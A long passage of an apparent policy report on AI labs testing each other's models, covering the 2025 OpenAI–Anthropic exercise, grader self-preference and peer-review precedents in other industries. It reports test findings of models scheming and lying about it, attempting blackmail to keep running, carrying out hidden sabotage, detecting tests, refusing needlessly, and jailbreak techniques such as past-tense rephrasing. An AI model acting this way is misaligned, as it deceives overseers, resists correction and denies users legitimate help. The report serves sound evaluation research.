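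*Theorist Toolbox* (2026) explains that honest reporting is only one of the stable outcomes, and that reviewers can do at least as well in others where their reports carry no information. In the example, reviewers who all cleared every model would each face a penalty of about 0.014 per review, compared with an average of 0.127 if they were all honest.

Miller and colleagues propose funding each reviewer's payments from the others, so that they cannot all profit from colluding. They also suggest choosing the comparison reviewer at random after the reports are in, and calling in an outside expert when the ratings look suspicious. If every available lab has the same motive, random choice offers little protection and the outside expert is the main safeguard.

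Researchers have proposed several of these methods for AI, but with AI models as the reporters. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction to evaluate and train language models, rewarding answers that help predict other models' answers. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) compares similar methods for AI systems that judge one another without a known correct answer. *Honest Reporting in Scored Oversight* (2026) develops scoring rules to keep an AI system honest, with AI governance as the main application. The auditor in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* is also an AI model. Ding's subsidy would pay labs for warnings that hint at their own progress, not for reviews of a competitor's model.

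Moving these methods from AI models to companies would be difficult. A developer can choose the rewards it uses to train a model, but a competing lab already has commercial interests, and the payments would have to outweigh them.

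## What AI labs' tests of each other's models have shown

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results, without bounties for accuracy or penalties for slanted reports. This appears to be the only public case of two leading labs agreeing to do so. Each lab rated its competitor's models above some of its own on certain tests. But neither stood to gain or lose much money from the results, so the exercise is better evidence about the practical difficulties of testing a rival's model than about honesty under pressure.

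### How the two labs tested each other

The labs ran their tests in June and July and released their reports at the same time, according to heise's *Jailbreak or drug lab?*. Each used the tests it had built for its own models, and also ran them on those models for comparison. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and published its report on 27 August (OpenAI, 2025). Anthropic tested four OpenAI models: GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which answer directly, and o3 and o4-mini, which first reason through a problem in writing. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic left out o3-pro because the model did not work with the API that Anthropic's testing tools best supported.

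OpenAI tested the Claude models through Anthropic's public API. Both labs relaxed some safeguards outside the models because those safeguards would have interfered with the tests. But the exercise covered only public models, so neither lab tested a version with the model's own refusals removed, like the one OpenAI later gave SecureBio.

OpenAI did not say in its report whether Anthropic saw a draft or could ask for changes, so readers cannot tell whether the labs negotiated the wording.

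### OpenAI's results

The Claude models followed their instructions very well. In one test, OpenAI put a password in the instructions that a business would give the model, then posed as a user and tried to trick the model into revealing it. o3 and both Claude models got perfect scores. In a harder version, the Claude models matched or slightly beat o3 and o4-mini. They also did better than o3 when a user pressed them to break the business's rules.

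OpenAI cautioned against reading too much into that last result. Its testers had found the awkward conversations by probing OpenAI's own models, then replayed them word for word to Claude. Claude may have had other weaknesses that nobody looked for. A lab's tests are likely to be best at catching the mistakes its own models make, so it could miss dangers in a competitor's model even without meaning to be lenient.

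OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did slightly better than the Claude models on OpenAI's jailbreak test, but after reading many of the failures, OpenAI's staff decided that mistakes by the automatic grader explained most of the gap. OpenAI had disguised each of 60 forbidden questions in about 20 ways, for example by translating it or adding distracting instructions, and based the score on the most harmful tenth of the attempts. The Claude models were most vulnerable to questions put in the past tense. Both answered when asked which tactics for promoting racism had worked best in the past, while o3 and o4-mini resisted.

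In another test, the model played a maths tutor who must not give away the answer, while simulated students tried to persuade it to. OpenAI's reasoning models did very well, but so did Sonnet 4 with reasoning off, which beat Opus 4 with reasoning on by a wide margin. OpenAI's models also accept an extra layer of instructions from an app's developer, and with it o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 above 0.75. OpenAI mentioned these scores but left them out of the main comparison because Claude had no equivalent feature. A lab that wanted to make its own models look better could have included them, arguing that this is how customers really use the product.

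The results on hallucination, when a model states something false as fact, are the easiest to slant. OpenAI asked factual questions without letting the models look anything up. The Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in some tests, so they gave few false answers. In a test about real people, they refused almost ten times as often as o3, which gave more than twice as many fully correct answers but also made more things up. On a set of short factual questions, the ratio of right to wrong answers was about the same for o3 and the two Claude models.

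OpenAI reported both that Claude invented the fewest facts and that it refused the most questions, though a reviewer could truthfully have reported only one of these findings. OpenAI counted a refusal as better than a wrong answer, which favoured Claude, but it also called the refusals a limit on Claude's usefulness and recommended that Anthropic give the area "specific attention". It said that all the models do extremely well on such questions once they can browse the web.

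OpenAI also tested for scheming, which here meant taking a forbidden or dishonest action and then lying about it. It ran each model 100 times through each of 13 scenarios it had built with Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. In one, the model could get access to a powerful tool only by promising not to use it. In another, it faced an impossible programming task and could falsely claim to have finished. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of scheming. Opus 4 schemed more with reasoning on than off, and o4-mini did about as badly.

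Overall, OpenAI found almost no difference in scheming between the two companies' models. It had developed nearly all the scenarios against its own smaller reasoning models, which may have biased the comparison against those models. Some models also detected that they were being tested, which may partly explain their good behaviour.

### Anthropic's results

In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Anthropic reported that OpenAI's o3 behaved better than its own Claude Opus 4 on most of the qualities it measured. OpenAI's other three models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, did worse than the Claude models, especially when a simulated user wanted help with something harmful. They gave detailed help with drug synthesis, biological weapons and planning terrorist attacks.

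Accounts of the same finding differ on how much persuasion the models needed to comply. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* says in its summary that they often needed little more than a direct request. According to heise, it took a lot of repetition and a flimsy excuse, such as a claim to be doing research to prevent harm. The first account makes the models sound considerably more dangerous, though neither comes from a competitor trying to slant the finding.

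Both labs' models had trouble with sycophancy, or agreeing with users too readily. In some conversations, a model first challenged a simulated user's paranoid beliefs, then began to endorse them. This happened most often with Opus 4 and GPT-4.1. Every model tried blackmail in at least some scenarios where it had a clear opportunity and a strong reason to keep itself running. Opus 4 was slightly more likely than the others to report its fictional employer's crimes to outsiders.

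In Anthropic's tests, o3 had the highest rate of needless refusals, at about 4% in a set of extreme cases, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. Each lab found that a leading model from the other refused too much, but OpenAI asked about obscure facts and Anthropic about ethically awkward situations, so the two results don't conflict. Still, the pattern shows how much the results depend on who picks the tests. Anthropic said that designing such scenarios involves "an enormous number of degrees of freedom" and gave this as a reason for labs to compare notes.

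Anthropic also made a judgment call in interpreting its sabotage tests. It gave the models ordinary tasks along with a harmful side task to carry out unnoticed. The Claude models succeeded more often, which Anthropic attributed mainly to their greater general skill as agents. After Anthropic adjusted for skill, o4-mini looked relatively effective at sabotage. The unadjusted figure is more useful for judging how much damage a model could do, and the adjusted figure for judging whether it has a special talent for evading oversight. The adjustment may well have been right, but it helped Anthropic's own models, and a biased reviewer could have made the same adjustment for that purpose.

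Anthropic acknowledged that its methods might have been unfair to OpenAI in several ways. Most of its tests had models use tools by writing plain text, which is not how OpenAI recommends using its reasoning models. Some tests relied on prefilling, where the tester writes the opening words of the model's answer, and OpenAI's API did not offer outsiders that option. Anthropic also used Claude to summarise and score much of the output. OpenAI also acknowledged that it knew its own models far better and said it was not attempting an exact comparison.

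### Why the results say little about incentives

Nobody could have gained much from a false alarm in this exercise, because the models were already on sale and a frightening report could not delay their release. OpenAI had launched a successor, GPT-5, in early August, and the company answered several of Anthropic's criticisms by pointing to improvements in it. No government was waiting to act on the findings. VentureBeat suggested that businesses might use the reports to choose between models, but losing a few customers would have cost a lab far less than a blocked launch.

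Both labs had also volunteered, and companies that choose to open their models to each other probably expect fair treatment. Their good behaviour is therefore weak evidence of how xAI and OpenAI would act if a government required them to do the same. The two labs completed only one round, which is not enough to show whether retaliation or mutual leniency would develop. Both reports were released together, so neither lab could adjust its findings in response to the other's.

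The results also cannot rule out that the labs were lenient with each other. Anthropic concluded that none of the models was egregiously misaligned, but lenient reviewers might have concluded the same, and heise noted that the two teams praised each other's work. However, Anthropic also reported publicly that three of OpenAI's models would help with biological weapons, which it would probably have left out if it were trying to protect a competitor.

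The favourable findings are somewhat credible because they went against the reviewers' interests. Anthropic had no commercial reason to say that o3 behaved better than Opus 4. Still, praising a rival does a lab little harm when the products are about to be replaced, and a lab might be less willing to do so if its praise would help a competitor launch first.

OpenAI said Anthropic's tests mostly matched its own research priorities but also covered areas it had not emphasised, such as whistleblowing. This shows that outsiders from a competing lab can add something, and it supports Musk's argument for fresh eyes. OpenAI found it fairly easy to run tests on Claude, though it wanted more standard tools. When the results came out, Zaremba called for more such tests.

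### Anthropic cuts off OpenAI's access

The dispute over OpenAI's use of Claude Code began after the labs had tested each other's models but before they published the results. Anthropic announced on 1 August 2025 that it had revoked OpenAI's access to the Claude API (Crouse, 2025, *Claude API Controversy*). Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude to build a competing product, train a competing model without approval or reverse-engineer the service. OpenAI replied that evaluating other companies' systems to measure progress and improve safety was standard in the industry.

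OpenAI's access to Claude served both product research and safety testing. The company had connected Claude to its internal tools and was comparing it with its own models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*. The comparisons covered coding, creative writing, and how Claude handled requests involving child sexual abuse material, self-harm and defamation. Even the safety tests could give a lab commercially useful information, such as how often a rival's model annoys customers by refusing requests.

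Anthropic said it would continue to provide access "for the purposes of benchmarking and safety evaluations". Crouse took this to mean that OpenAI could still run such tests, but The Decoder reported that Anthropic had not clarified whether OpenAI would qualify. OpenAI called Anthropic's decision to restrict its access disappointing and pointed out that it had not restricted Anthropic's. The two labs still published their test results less than four weeks later.

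Anthropic had already restricted access to Claude for competitive reasons that summer. In June it cut off most of Windsurf's access after reports that OpenAI planned to buy the coding-tool company. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan cited a shortage of computing power, but also said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI".

A rival reviewer would therefore have as much reason as an independent evaluator to keep good relations with the developer, which could cite its ordinary commercial terms to withdraw access. This dispute also came just before a major launch, which is when every review under Musk's plan would take place.

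### What has happened since

OpenAI and Anthropic nearly agreed to test each other's models again. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported on the talks, which seem to have begun before that summer's break-ins. The labs were drawing up contracts when they abandoned the deal for unknown reasons, according to Ehsan's *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (2026), which relied on The AI Daily Brief's summary of the reporting.

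Ehsan, writing for investors, suggests that possible reasons include the risk of copying and the risk that a rival's written warning could become evidence in court. Musk had said that if a lab released a model after a competitor warned about it, "the liability in that case would be enormous". A lab that accepts reviews therefore takes on a legal risk that labs outside the scheme avoid. Ehsan concludes that cross-testing is unlikely to last unless it is compulsory for all labs.

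This is speculation about the failed deal, but fear of liability could affect how honestly labs review each other. If a developer's lawyers fear any written warning, they may advise a delay even when the engineers think the warning is wrong, which would make a false alarm more useful to a competitor. A clean report would also become more useful, because the developer could show it to a court as proof of care, and two labs could trade such reports. Ehsan worries that two dominant labs certifying each other could keep smaller companies out without making anyone much safer.

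Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months". No second public exchange has followed, and Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and the Chinese labs do not appear to have joined any reciprocal exercise.

Labs still test competitors' public models without asking. Amodei's remarks about DeepSeek came from such tests. In a larger study, members of Anthropic's fellowship programme and researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, another AI company, wrote over 300,000 scenarios that forced a model to choose between conflicting principles. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI often responded very differently, and so did models from the same company. The team used the disagreements to find contradictions in the written rules that developers give their models, rather than to rank the companies by danger. Anthropic has also released Petri, an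 open-source tool in which AI agents build test environments for other models, so anyone can audit a model they have access to.

For unreleased models, developers choose and often pay their outside testers. Google DeepMind's external testers select their own methods, but the company's staff rate how serious the results are and write the reports, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). xAI told the institute that it had commissioned outside tests but did not name the testers, so the public cannot judge how independent they were.

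### When an AI model does the grading

A lab can treat a rival's model unfairly without meaning to. Safety tests produce far more text than people can read. In one part of the 2025 exercise, Anthropic had an AI agent carry out 50 investigations of each model, each about 100 turns long. Labs therefore use AI models to grade the transcripts, and the most convenient grader is usually one of their own.

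OpenAI found that the automatic grader in its jailbreak test had marked some safe answers as failures. One prompt came from a landlord who despised babies, old people and disabled people, and asked what to tell them while staying within the law. Sonnet 4 refused to help with discrimination, and the grader passed it. Opus 4 listed lawful criteria such as credit history and told the landlord to apply them equally to everyone. The grader failed this answer, though it was also safe. It made such mistakes with every model, typically when the model redirected the user instead of bluntly refusing, but it made more of them with the two Claude models.

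OpenAI found the errors because its staff read the transcripts, and it reported that most of Claude's apparent disadvantage was not real. If it had published only the raw scores, it would have made Claude look less safe than o3 without stating anything untrue, so a reviewer could exaggerate a rival's dangers just by not reading the transcripts.

A small grading bias can matter when real failures are rare. Suppose two models each give a harmful answer to 10 out of 1,000 prompts, and the grader catches all of them. If it also wrongly marks as harmful 1% of the safe answers from its own lab's model and 3% of those from the rival's, it will report about 20 harmful answers for its own lab's model and 40 for the rival's. The rival's model would look twice as dangerous, though the two are equally safe. The same bias would barely affect a result as extreme as SecureBio's 2.1% refusal rate.

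Researchers have measured how much AI graders favour their own answers (self-preference) and those of related models (family preference). *Play Favorites* (2025) adjusted statistically for answer quality, since the favoured answers might really be better. After the adjustment, GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still gave their own answers higher scores, and GPT and Claude graders also favoured other models from their families. Llama and Mistral models showed no family preference, and one small Llama model marked its own answers down. The effect was modest, equivalent to a gap of about 0.02 in their scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

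Other experiments have found both larger and smaller effects. *UDA* (2025) had several large models choose between pairs of answers, and compared each model's judgements of its own answers with the other graders' judgements. On one widely used set of questions, the models ranged from 38% too harsh on themselves to 90% too generous. The larger models favoured themselves less when they could see the real names of the models they were judging, while the smaller models favoured themselves more. Hiding the names to prevent favouritism may therefore make some graders less fair.

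*Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested whether a large grader would favour smaller models from its own family. Gemma picked models from its own family 3.80% more often than the other graders did, and Llama 2.63% more often, but Qwen picked its own 2.78% less often. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested graders that handle images as well as text. All showed some self-preference, which was relatively strong in Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and relatively weak in GPT-4o. Models built on Qwen also favoured each other in nine of twelve pairings.

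One possible reason a model gives higher marks to answers from its own family is that their wording is more predictable to it than other models' wording. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) examined this with panels of graders that never scored their own answers, so any favouritism had to come from family ties. The researchers measured the probability each grader assigned to the text it marked, then checked how much of the family effect this explained. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tried to reduce self-preference by changing the style of the answers and the data used in the later stages of training.

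The direction of graders' bias varies from model to model, so nobody can correct for it by assuming that a Claude grader favors Claude and subtracting a fixed amount. But a lab could measure its own graders' biases and, if it had several graders, pick the one that made the rival look worst, or best, and defend the choice as a technical matter.

These experiments mostly concern the quality of answers. A grader that prefers prose from its own model family may not rate that family's dangerous behaviour more leniently. The experiments also do not test whether an AI grader would deliberately protect another model from a damaging rating, which would lead a reviewer to under-report dangers. The size of either effect in a real safety review is uncertain.

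If Claude favoured its own family when it scored the transcripts from Anthropic's 2025 tests, o3 scored better than Opus 4 despite that bias. The finding that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with misuse is more suspect, because it is the kind of result that bias would produce. But in OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, those two models were also the easiest to defeat, even though the grader erred more often against Claude.

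## What happened when competitors judged competitors in other industries

OpenAI and Anthropic had little to gain from slanting their 2025 reports on each other's models, but companies in other industries have judged competitors with much more money at stake. Boiler-part companies, drug companies, and students competing for a cash prize raised doubtful alarms about competitors' products. The big audit firms never failed one another. Nuclear utilities have been strict with each other, but under conditions that AI labs do not share.

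### A safety committee and a boiler device

For decades McDonnell & Miller led the American market in low-water fuel cut-offs, which stop the fuel when the water in a boiler runs low. Without one, the boiler can overheat and explode. The company's device used a float that fell with the water. A newcomer, Hydrolevel, used an electrical probe instead, with a delay of 60 to 90 seconds so that the surging and bubbling of boiling water would not keep switching off the fuel needlessly. In early 1971 Brooklyn Union Gas, a major customer of McDonnell & Miller, decided to switch to Hydrolevel's device.

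The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) writes the safety code for boilers, which 46 states had adopted. Volunteers from industry do much of the work. John James, McDonnell & Miller's vice-president for research, was vice-chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted the section on cut-offs, and T. R. Hardin, who worked for a boiler insurer, was its chairman. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit in *Hydrolevel Corp. v. American Soc. of Mechanical Engineers, Inc* (1981), the two men drafted a letter asking ASME whether a cut-off could include a time delay, and worded it so that the answer would be no. The letter did not mention Hydrolevel, and another McDonnell & Miller executive signed it.

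ASME's staff forwarded the letter to Hardin, the chairman of the relevant subcommittee, so he also wrote the reply. He classed it as an "unofficial communication", so nobody else on the subcommittee had to see it. It went out on ASME's stationery with a staff member's signature. Hardin wrote that a cut-off must act immediately when the water reaches the lowest visible point on the boiler's gauge, and that with a delay there would be "no positive assurance" against the water falling to a dangerous level. The court pointed out that this did not follow, because an installer could mount the device high enough for the fuel to stop in time even after the delay.

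McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used the letter to persuade customers that Hydrolevel's device was unsafe. Hydrolevel found out in early 1972 from a former customer and asked ASME for a correction. By then James chaired the subcommittee. According to Texas A&M University's *American Society Of Mechanical Engineering (ASME) Versus Hydrolevel Corp*, he stayed out of the discussion but helped draft a critical part of the new reply, which upheld part of the original letter. Customers remained wary, and Hydrolevel eventually went bankrupt.

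Hydrolevel sued in 1975, after James's part in the original letter became public. McDonnell & Miller settled for $750,000 and the insurer for $75,000. ASME went to trial, arguing that it had gained nothing from its volunteers' conduct. It lost, and in 1982 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld its liability by six votes to three in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corporation*. The majority reasoned that James and Hardin had used ASME's reputation, and that ASME was best placed to prevent such abuse. If ASME were liable only for acts it had approved, it would have a reason to supervise its volunteers as little as possible. After a second trial on damages, the case ended with ASME paying $4.75 million.

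ASME changed its procedures to require at least five people to review every interpretation before release. It also began publishing its replies to non-standard questions, which it had previously shared only with the person asking. Its letters told readers they could appeal. Staff and committee members had to sign a pledge to follow detailed conflict-of-interest rules.

McDonnell & Miller's false alarm worked even though the company had no power to ban the device and never published a false test result. It chose the question, arranged for a friendly expert to answer it and let customers draw their own conclusions. The courts eventually uncovered what had happened, but the Supreme Court did not rule until eleven years after the letter. In a later standards fight, *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court refused antitrust immunity to a steel-conduit maker that had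 helped pack a fire-safety association's meeting with new members to vote down plastic conduit.

### Drug makers' petitions against generic rivals

American drug companies can raise safety concerns about a competitor's product directly with the government, much as labs would under Musk's plan. Anyone can file a "citizen petition" asking the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to take or not take an action. Brand-name drug companies often use these petitions to ask the FDA to require more tests of a generic copy before approving it. They typically question whether the copy delivers the same amount of the active ingredient to the body at the same rate.

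Carrier and Minniti (2016), in *Citizen Petitions*, cite estimates that a brand-name drug loses between 45% and 90% of its market share within twelve months of a generic's arrival. Delaying the generic by even a few months can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Empirical Evidence of Drug Pricing Games* (2017). The brand company can profit from a petition against the generic even if the FDA rejects it, because the agency must address the merits of every petition and may hold up the generic while its scientists do so.

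In 2007 Congress tried to stop this by adding section 505(q) to the drug law. The section covers petitions aimed at a pending generic application. The FDA had to decide each petition within 180 days, later cut to 150, and could not delay the generic in the meantime unless public health required it. The agency could now also dismiss a petition at once if the filer's main purpose was delay and the petition raised no valid scientific or regulatory issue on its face.

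The law also makes petitioners certify, under penalty of perjury, that the petition includes representative unfavorable data they know of and that they took reasonable steps to find such data. In the same certification, they must give the approximate date they learned the information they rely on and name anyone paying them to file. The certification addresses over-reporting directly because it concerns what the petitioner knew, not only whether the petition turns out to be right.

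These rules do not seem to have deterred many companies. Carrier and Minniti examined the 124 petitions of this type filed from 2011 to 2015 and found that brand companies made up 92% of the filers. The FDA had issued 109 substantive decisions by the time of the study, which the researchers counted as nine grants and 100 denials. In the last four of those years, only four of 91 petitions succeeded. In the previous decade, before and just after the law changed, the FDA had granted 19% of brand companies' petitions and 28% of generic companies', according to FDA Law Blog's *New Study Examines Citizen Petitions; Concludes that Petitions are on the Rise* (2012).

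The 92% denial rate depends partly on how Carrier and Minniti classified 23 decisions in which the FDA granted part of a petition and refused the rest. They classed 17 of these as essentially denied, often because the agency had agreed only to supply information or to keep an issue in mind. Counting all 23 as successes would still leave about three-quarters of the petitions denied in full.

A company whose petition failed may have sincerely believed that a copy needed more testing, but the timing of the petitions is harder to explain innocently. *Five Actions to Stop Citizen Petition Abuse* notes that about 39% of them arrived within six months of the expiry of a patent or other exclusive right, when a generic was most likely to enter the market, and that the FDA denied 98% of these. Bayer filed one the day before a patent on its Mirena contraceptive device expired. Teva filed eight to delay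 a generic version of its multiple-sclerosis drug Copaxone.

Petitioners also found ways around the deadline. Purdue filed a petition against a generic version of its painkiller OxyContin in July 2012, filed another on the same subject in August, and withdrew the first in October. The FDA rejected the second 191 days after the first was filed. The average petition more than doubled in length over the five years, which gave the agency's scientists more to read. The FDA granted only 3% of petitions longer than average.

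The FDA told Congress that six petitions since fiscal 2008 had delayed eight generic drugs, by between 9 and 138 days. Carrier and Minniti consider the agency's definition of delay too narrow. They found six generics that the FDA approved on the same day it rejected the petition against them, and 17 more approved in the same month, which suggests that the agency had been waiting to resolve the petitions first. The best-known long delay happened before the new law. Healthcare Brew's *Citizen petitions can curb generic drug competition, costing billions* (2023) reported one study's finding that petitions held up generic versions of the sleeping pill Ambien for 1,225 days, while its maker, Sanofi, sold $3.1 billion worth of the drug.

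The FDA repeatedly told Congress that section 505(q) might not be discouraging petitions meant mainly to delay. Yet in the years Carrier and Minniti studied, the agency never used its power to dismiss such a petition immediately. To do so, officials would have had to decide that the filer mainly wanted delay and that its long technical petition raised no valid issue. If they mistakenly dismissed a real danger, patients could suffer and the agency would take the blame.

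Some warnings from competitors were right. In 2011, Lehigh Valley Technologies and Glenmark petitioned the FDA to require limits on possibly cancer-causing impurities in oxycodone products. The agency agreed to their central request but refused several others. If the FDA had ignored all warnings from competitors, it would have missed this one, but it had to review about eleven failed petitions for each one that succeeded.

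### Students rating each other's envelopes

Court records and petition counts rarely show what a company believed when it raised an alarm. Laboratory experiments can give better evidence of what a judge believed, because the researchers know what the judge saw. *Tournaments and Office Politics* (Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm, 2010) reports an experiment in which students did simple office work and then rated one another's output, sometimes with a prize at stake.

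In the experiment described in Carpenter and colleagues' 2007 working paper, the 160 students worked in groups of eight. Each spent 30 minutes completing letters, printing them, addressing envelopes by hand and stuffing them. Everyone then counted the envelopes in each of the other students' boxes and rated the quality of one envelope from each on a scale from 0 to 1. An experimenter did the same. The researchers also hired a postal worker, who had no stake in the outcome, to count the envelopes and judge whether the post office could deliver them.

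One set of groups earned $1 for each envelope, adjusted for quality. In a second set, the student who produced the most also won a $25 bonus, about twice what a typical student earned from the envelopes alone, and only the experimenter's assessment affected the pay. A third set competed for the same bonus, but the experimenter's assessment was averaged with those of the seven other students, so a student could improve their chance of winning by marking everyone else down. A fourth set was paid by the envelope with peer ratings included and behaved much like the first, so the researchers combined the two.

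| Pay scheme | Envelopes made | Adjusted output, by the postal worker | Adjusted output, by the other students |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 per envelope | 13.7 | 11.1 | 11.7 |
| Bonus, peer ratings do not count | 14.8 | 12.3 | 11.3 |
| Bonus, peer ratings count | 12.3 | 9.6 | 7.6 |

When the ratings could decide the prize, students rated their competitors about 21% lower than the postal worker did. Without a prize, they rated them slightly higher than the postal worker did, though the difference could be chance. Students also miscounted their competitors' envelopes, although anyone could have recounted them. Nearly 80% of their counts matched the postal worker's when there was no prize, but fewer than half did when the ratings affected the prize. In nine cases, a student reported that a competitor had produced nothing. Students undercounted most when the competitor had made more envelopes than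 they had, which fits the earlier point that a trailing lab gains most from a false alarm.

Students also marked their competitors down by about 8% when there was a prize that their ratings couldn't affect. This result is statistically weak, but it suggests that competition can distort people's judgement even when they have nothing to gain from rating a rival unfairly. Staff at a reviewing lab could therefore be unfair to a rival's model without being told to, or without noticing.

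The students behaved worse when the task required judgement. Their quality ratings varied more than their counts and were more often too low when a bonus was at stake. Carpenter and colleagues had expected this, since a low opinion of somebody's handwriting is easier to justify to oneself than a false count. A safety reviewer could skew a judgement of how severe a danger is and justify it in the same way.

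Expecting unfair ratings also made people work less. Students produced 2.5 fewer envelopes when their competitors' ratings counted, and the researchers traced the drop to students who did not expect an honest count. If AI developers likewise expected rivals to exaggerate any dangers they found, the developers would have less reason to spend money making a model safer before a review.

The experiment was far from the situation of a frontier lab, since the prize was $25, the raters were students, and nobody punished a false rating or got a second round in which to retaliate. A later experiment, *Sabotage in Tournaments*, found that people sabotaged one another more when the gap between the prizes was larger, which is discouraging for an industry with billions at stake. It also found less sabotage when the instructions used the word "sabotage", which suggests that naming misconduct clearly can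 reduce it somewhat, at least when the stakes are small.

### Audit firms that reviewed each other

Auditors check companies' accounts on behalf of investors, and for about 25 years American audit firms also checked each other. Their professional body set up a programme in 1977 that required every member firm auditing public companies to undergo a review about every three years. The firm chose and paid another firm to review it. The reviewers examined its quality controls and a sample of its audits, then issued a public opinion that was clean, modified or adverse. A Public Oversight Board, funded by the profession, supervised the programme, and the federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), backed it.

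No major audit firm ever failed its review. A reviewing firm might have hoped to win clients by criticising a competitor, but it also had reasons for restraint. By the late 1990s there were only five big firms, and each knew that one of the others would soon review it. They faced the same kinds of lawsuits, and the same threat that the government would take over the reviews if the public lost confidence in auditors.

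The programme's most notorious report concerned Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron. In June 2001 the SEC had fined Andersen $7 million over its audits of another company, Waste Management. Enron went bankrupt that December after admitting that it had overstated its profits. About a month later, Andersen announced that Deloitte & Touche, one of its four main competitors, had given its quality controls a clean opinion. In June 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents, and the firm soon stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005.

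This does not prove that Deloitte hid anything, because a review of quality controls covers only a small share of a firm's audits, and a reviewer could honestly approve the controls and miss a disastrous audit. But Deloitte's opinion was of little use as a warning, and people outside the two firms could not easily tell whether the reviewers had been unlucky, careless or lenient. The difficulty with silence described earlier arose here even though the programme had trained reviewers, written standards and an oversight board.

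Some evidence also favours the programme. Gilles Hilary and Clive Lennox found in *The Credibility of Self-Regulation* (2005) that audit firms gained clients after clean opinions and lost clients after modified or adverse ones. They concluded that the reviews gave credible information about differences in quality between firms.

Both findings can be true, because the bad opinions went to smaller firms. A reviewer took little risk in criticising a small local firm, since that firm was unlikely to review it in return and its failure would hardly endanger the profession. So competitors' reviews may be informative across most of an industry and still fail for its largest members, where the damage would be greatest. The leading AI labs would all be in the same position as the big audit firms.

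Client movements are also an indirect measure of quality. Clients might have left a weak firm because of the reviewer's opinion, or because of problems that they and the reviewer had both noticed. The opinion was broadly right in either case, but in the second it gave clients less new information.

After Enron and other scandals, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect firms that audit public companies. The board inspects the largest firms every year and the rest at least every three years. Its inspectors do not work for competing firms, so the main conflict of interest disappeared.

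Clive Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman concluded in *Auditing the Auditors* (2010) that people knew less about which audit firms were good after public inspections began. The new inspectors published faults they found in particular audits but gave no overall verdict on the firm. By law, they also had to keep their criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if it fixed the problems within a year. Lennox and Pittman found that clients did not treat the inspection reports as useful signals of quality, and that the peer reviews that continued under the professional body became less informative.

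That does not mean audits became worse, since an inspector can make a firm improve without telling its clients how bad it was. Congress's rules on publication, rather than the inspectors' independence, caused much of the public's loss. An independent body could issue an overall opinion just as a competitor can.

### Nuclear plants as hostages of each other

American nuclear utilities had an unusually strong reason to be strict with each other. On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Only one company ran the plant, but every utility with a reactor faced public anger and the possibility of new rules or closure. Later that year, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise standards at all its plants.

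The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects each plant with a team of its own staff and experienced people on loan from other utilities. A visit typically lasts about two weeks. The inspectors watch operators and maintenance crews at work, interview them, and compare what they see with INPO's standards, which go beyond the legal minimum. The title of Joseph Rees's 1994 study of the system, *Hostages of Each Other*, refers to the industry's view that an accident at its worst plant could ruin even the best-run company, so each company had a stake in how the others behaved.

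INPO keeps its results private. It gives the utility a report and rates the plant overall, and at a yearly meeting chief executives learn how their plants compare with everyone else's. Rees describes this as a powerful form of pressure, because executives care about their standing among people who understand the business. Secrecy also makes it easier for workers to admit mistakes to inspectors, since they needn't worry that their words will appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. A public-interest group tried to obtain INPO reports that the regulator held, but in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the government could keep them confidential.

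Private pressure did not always work. INPO recognised the management problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania and criticised them for years, with little result. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the company a scathing letter about its management, and the company's chairman and president soon left. The company made changes on that scale only after the government had closed its plant and the rest of the industry had turned against its leaders.

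Rees therefore treats the NRC as essential to INPO's success. The commission licenses every commercial reactor, has inspectors stationed at the plants, and can see INPO's findings. A utility that ignores INPO risks a much tougher inspection by the NRC. INPO also has a reason not to hide serious faults, because the industry could lose the freedom to run its own inspections if the NRC found out.

Insurance gives the utilities another reason to take the reviews seriously. The insurer they jointly own requires them to belong to INPO and considers INPO's ratings when setting premiums. Utilities also have a financial reason not to overlook dangers at each other's plants. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear liability, the owners of all large reactors must help pay for a serious accident at any one of them once the damage exceeds the responsible plant's own insurance. Each owner's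 share can now exceed $150 million per reactor.

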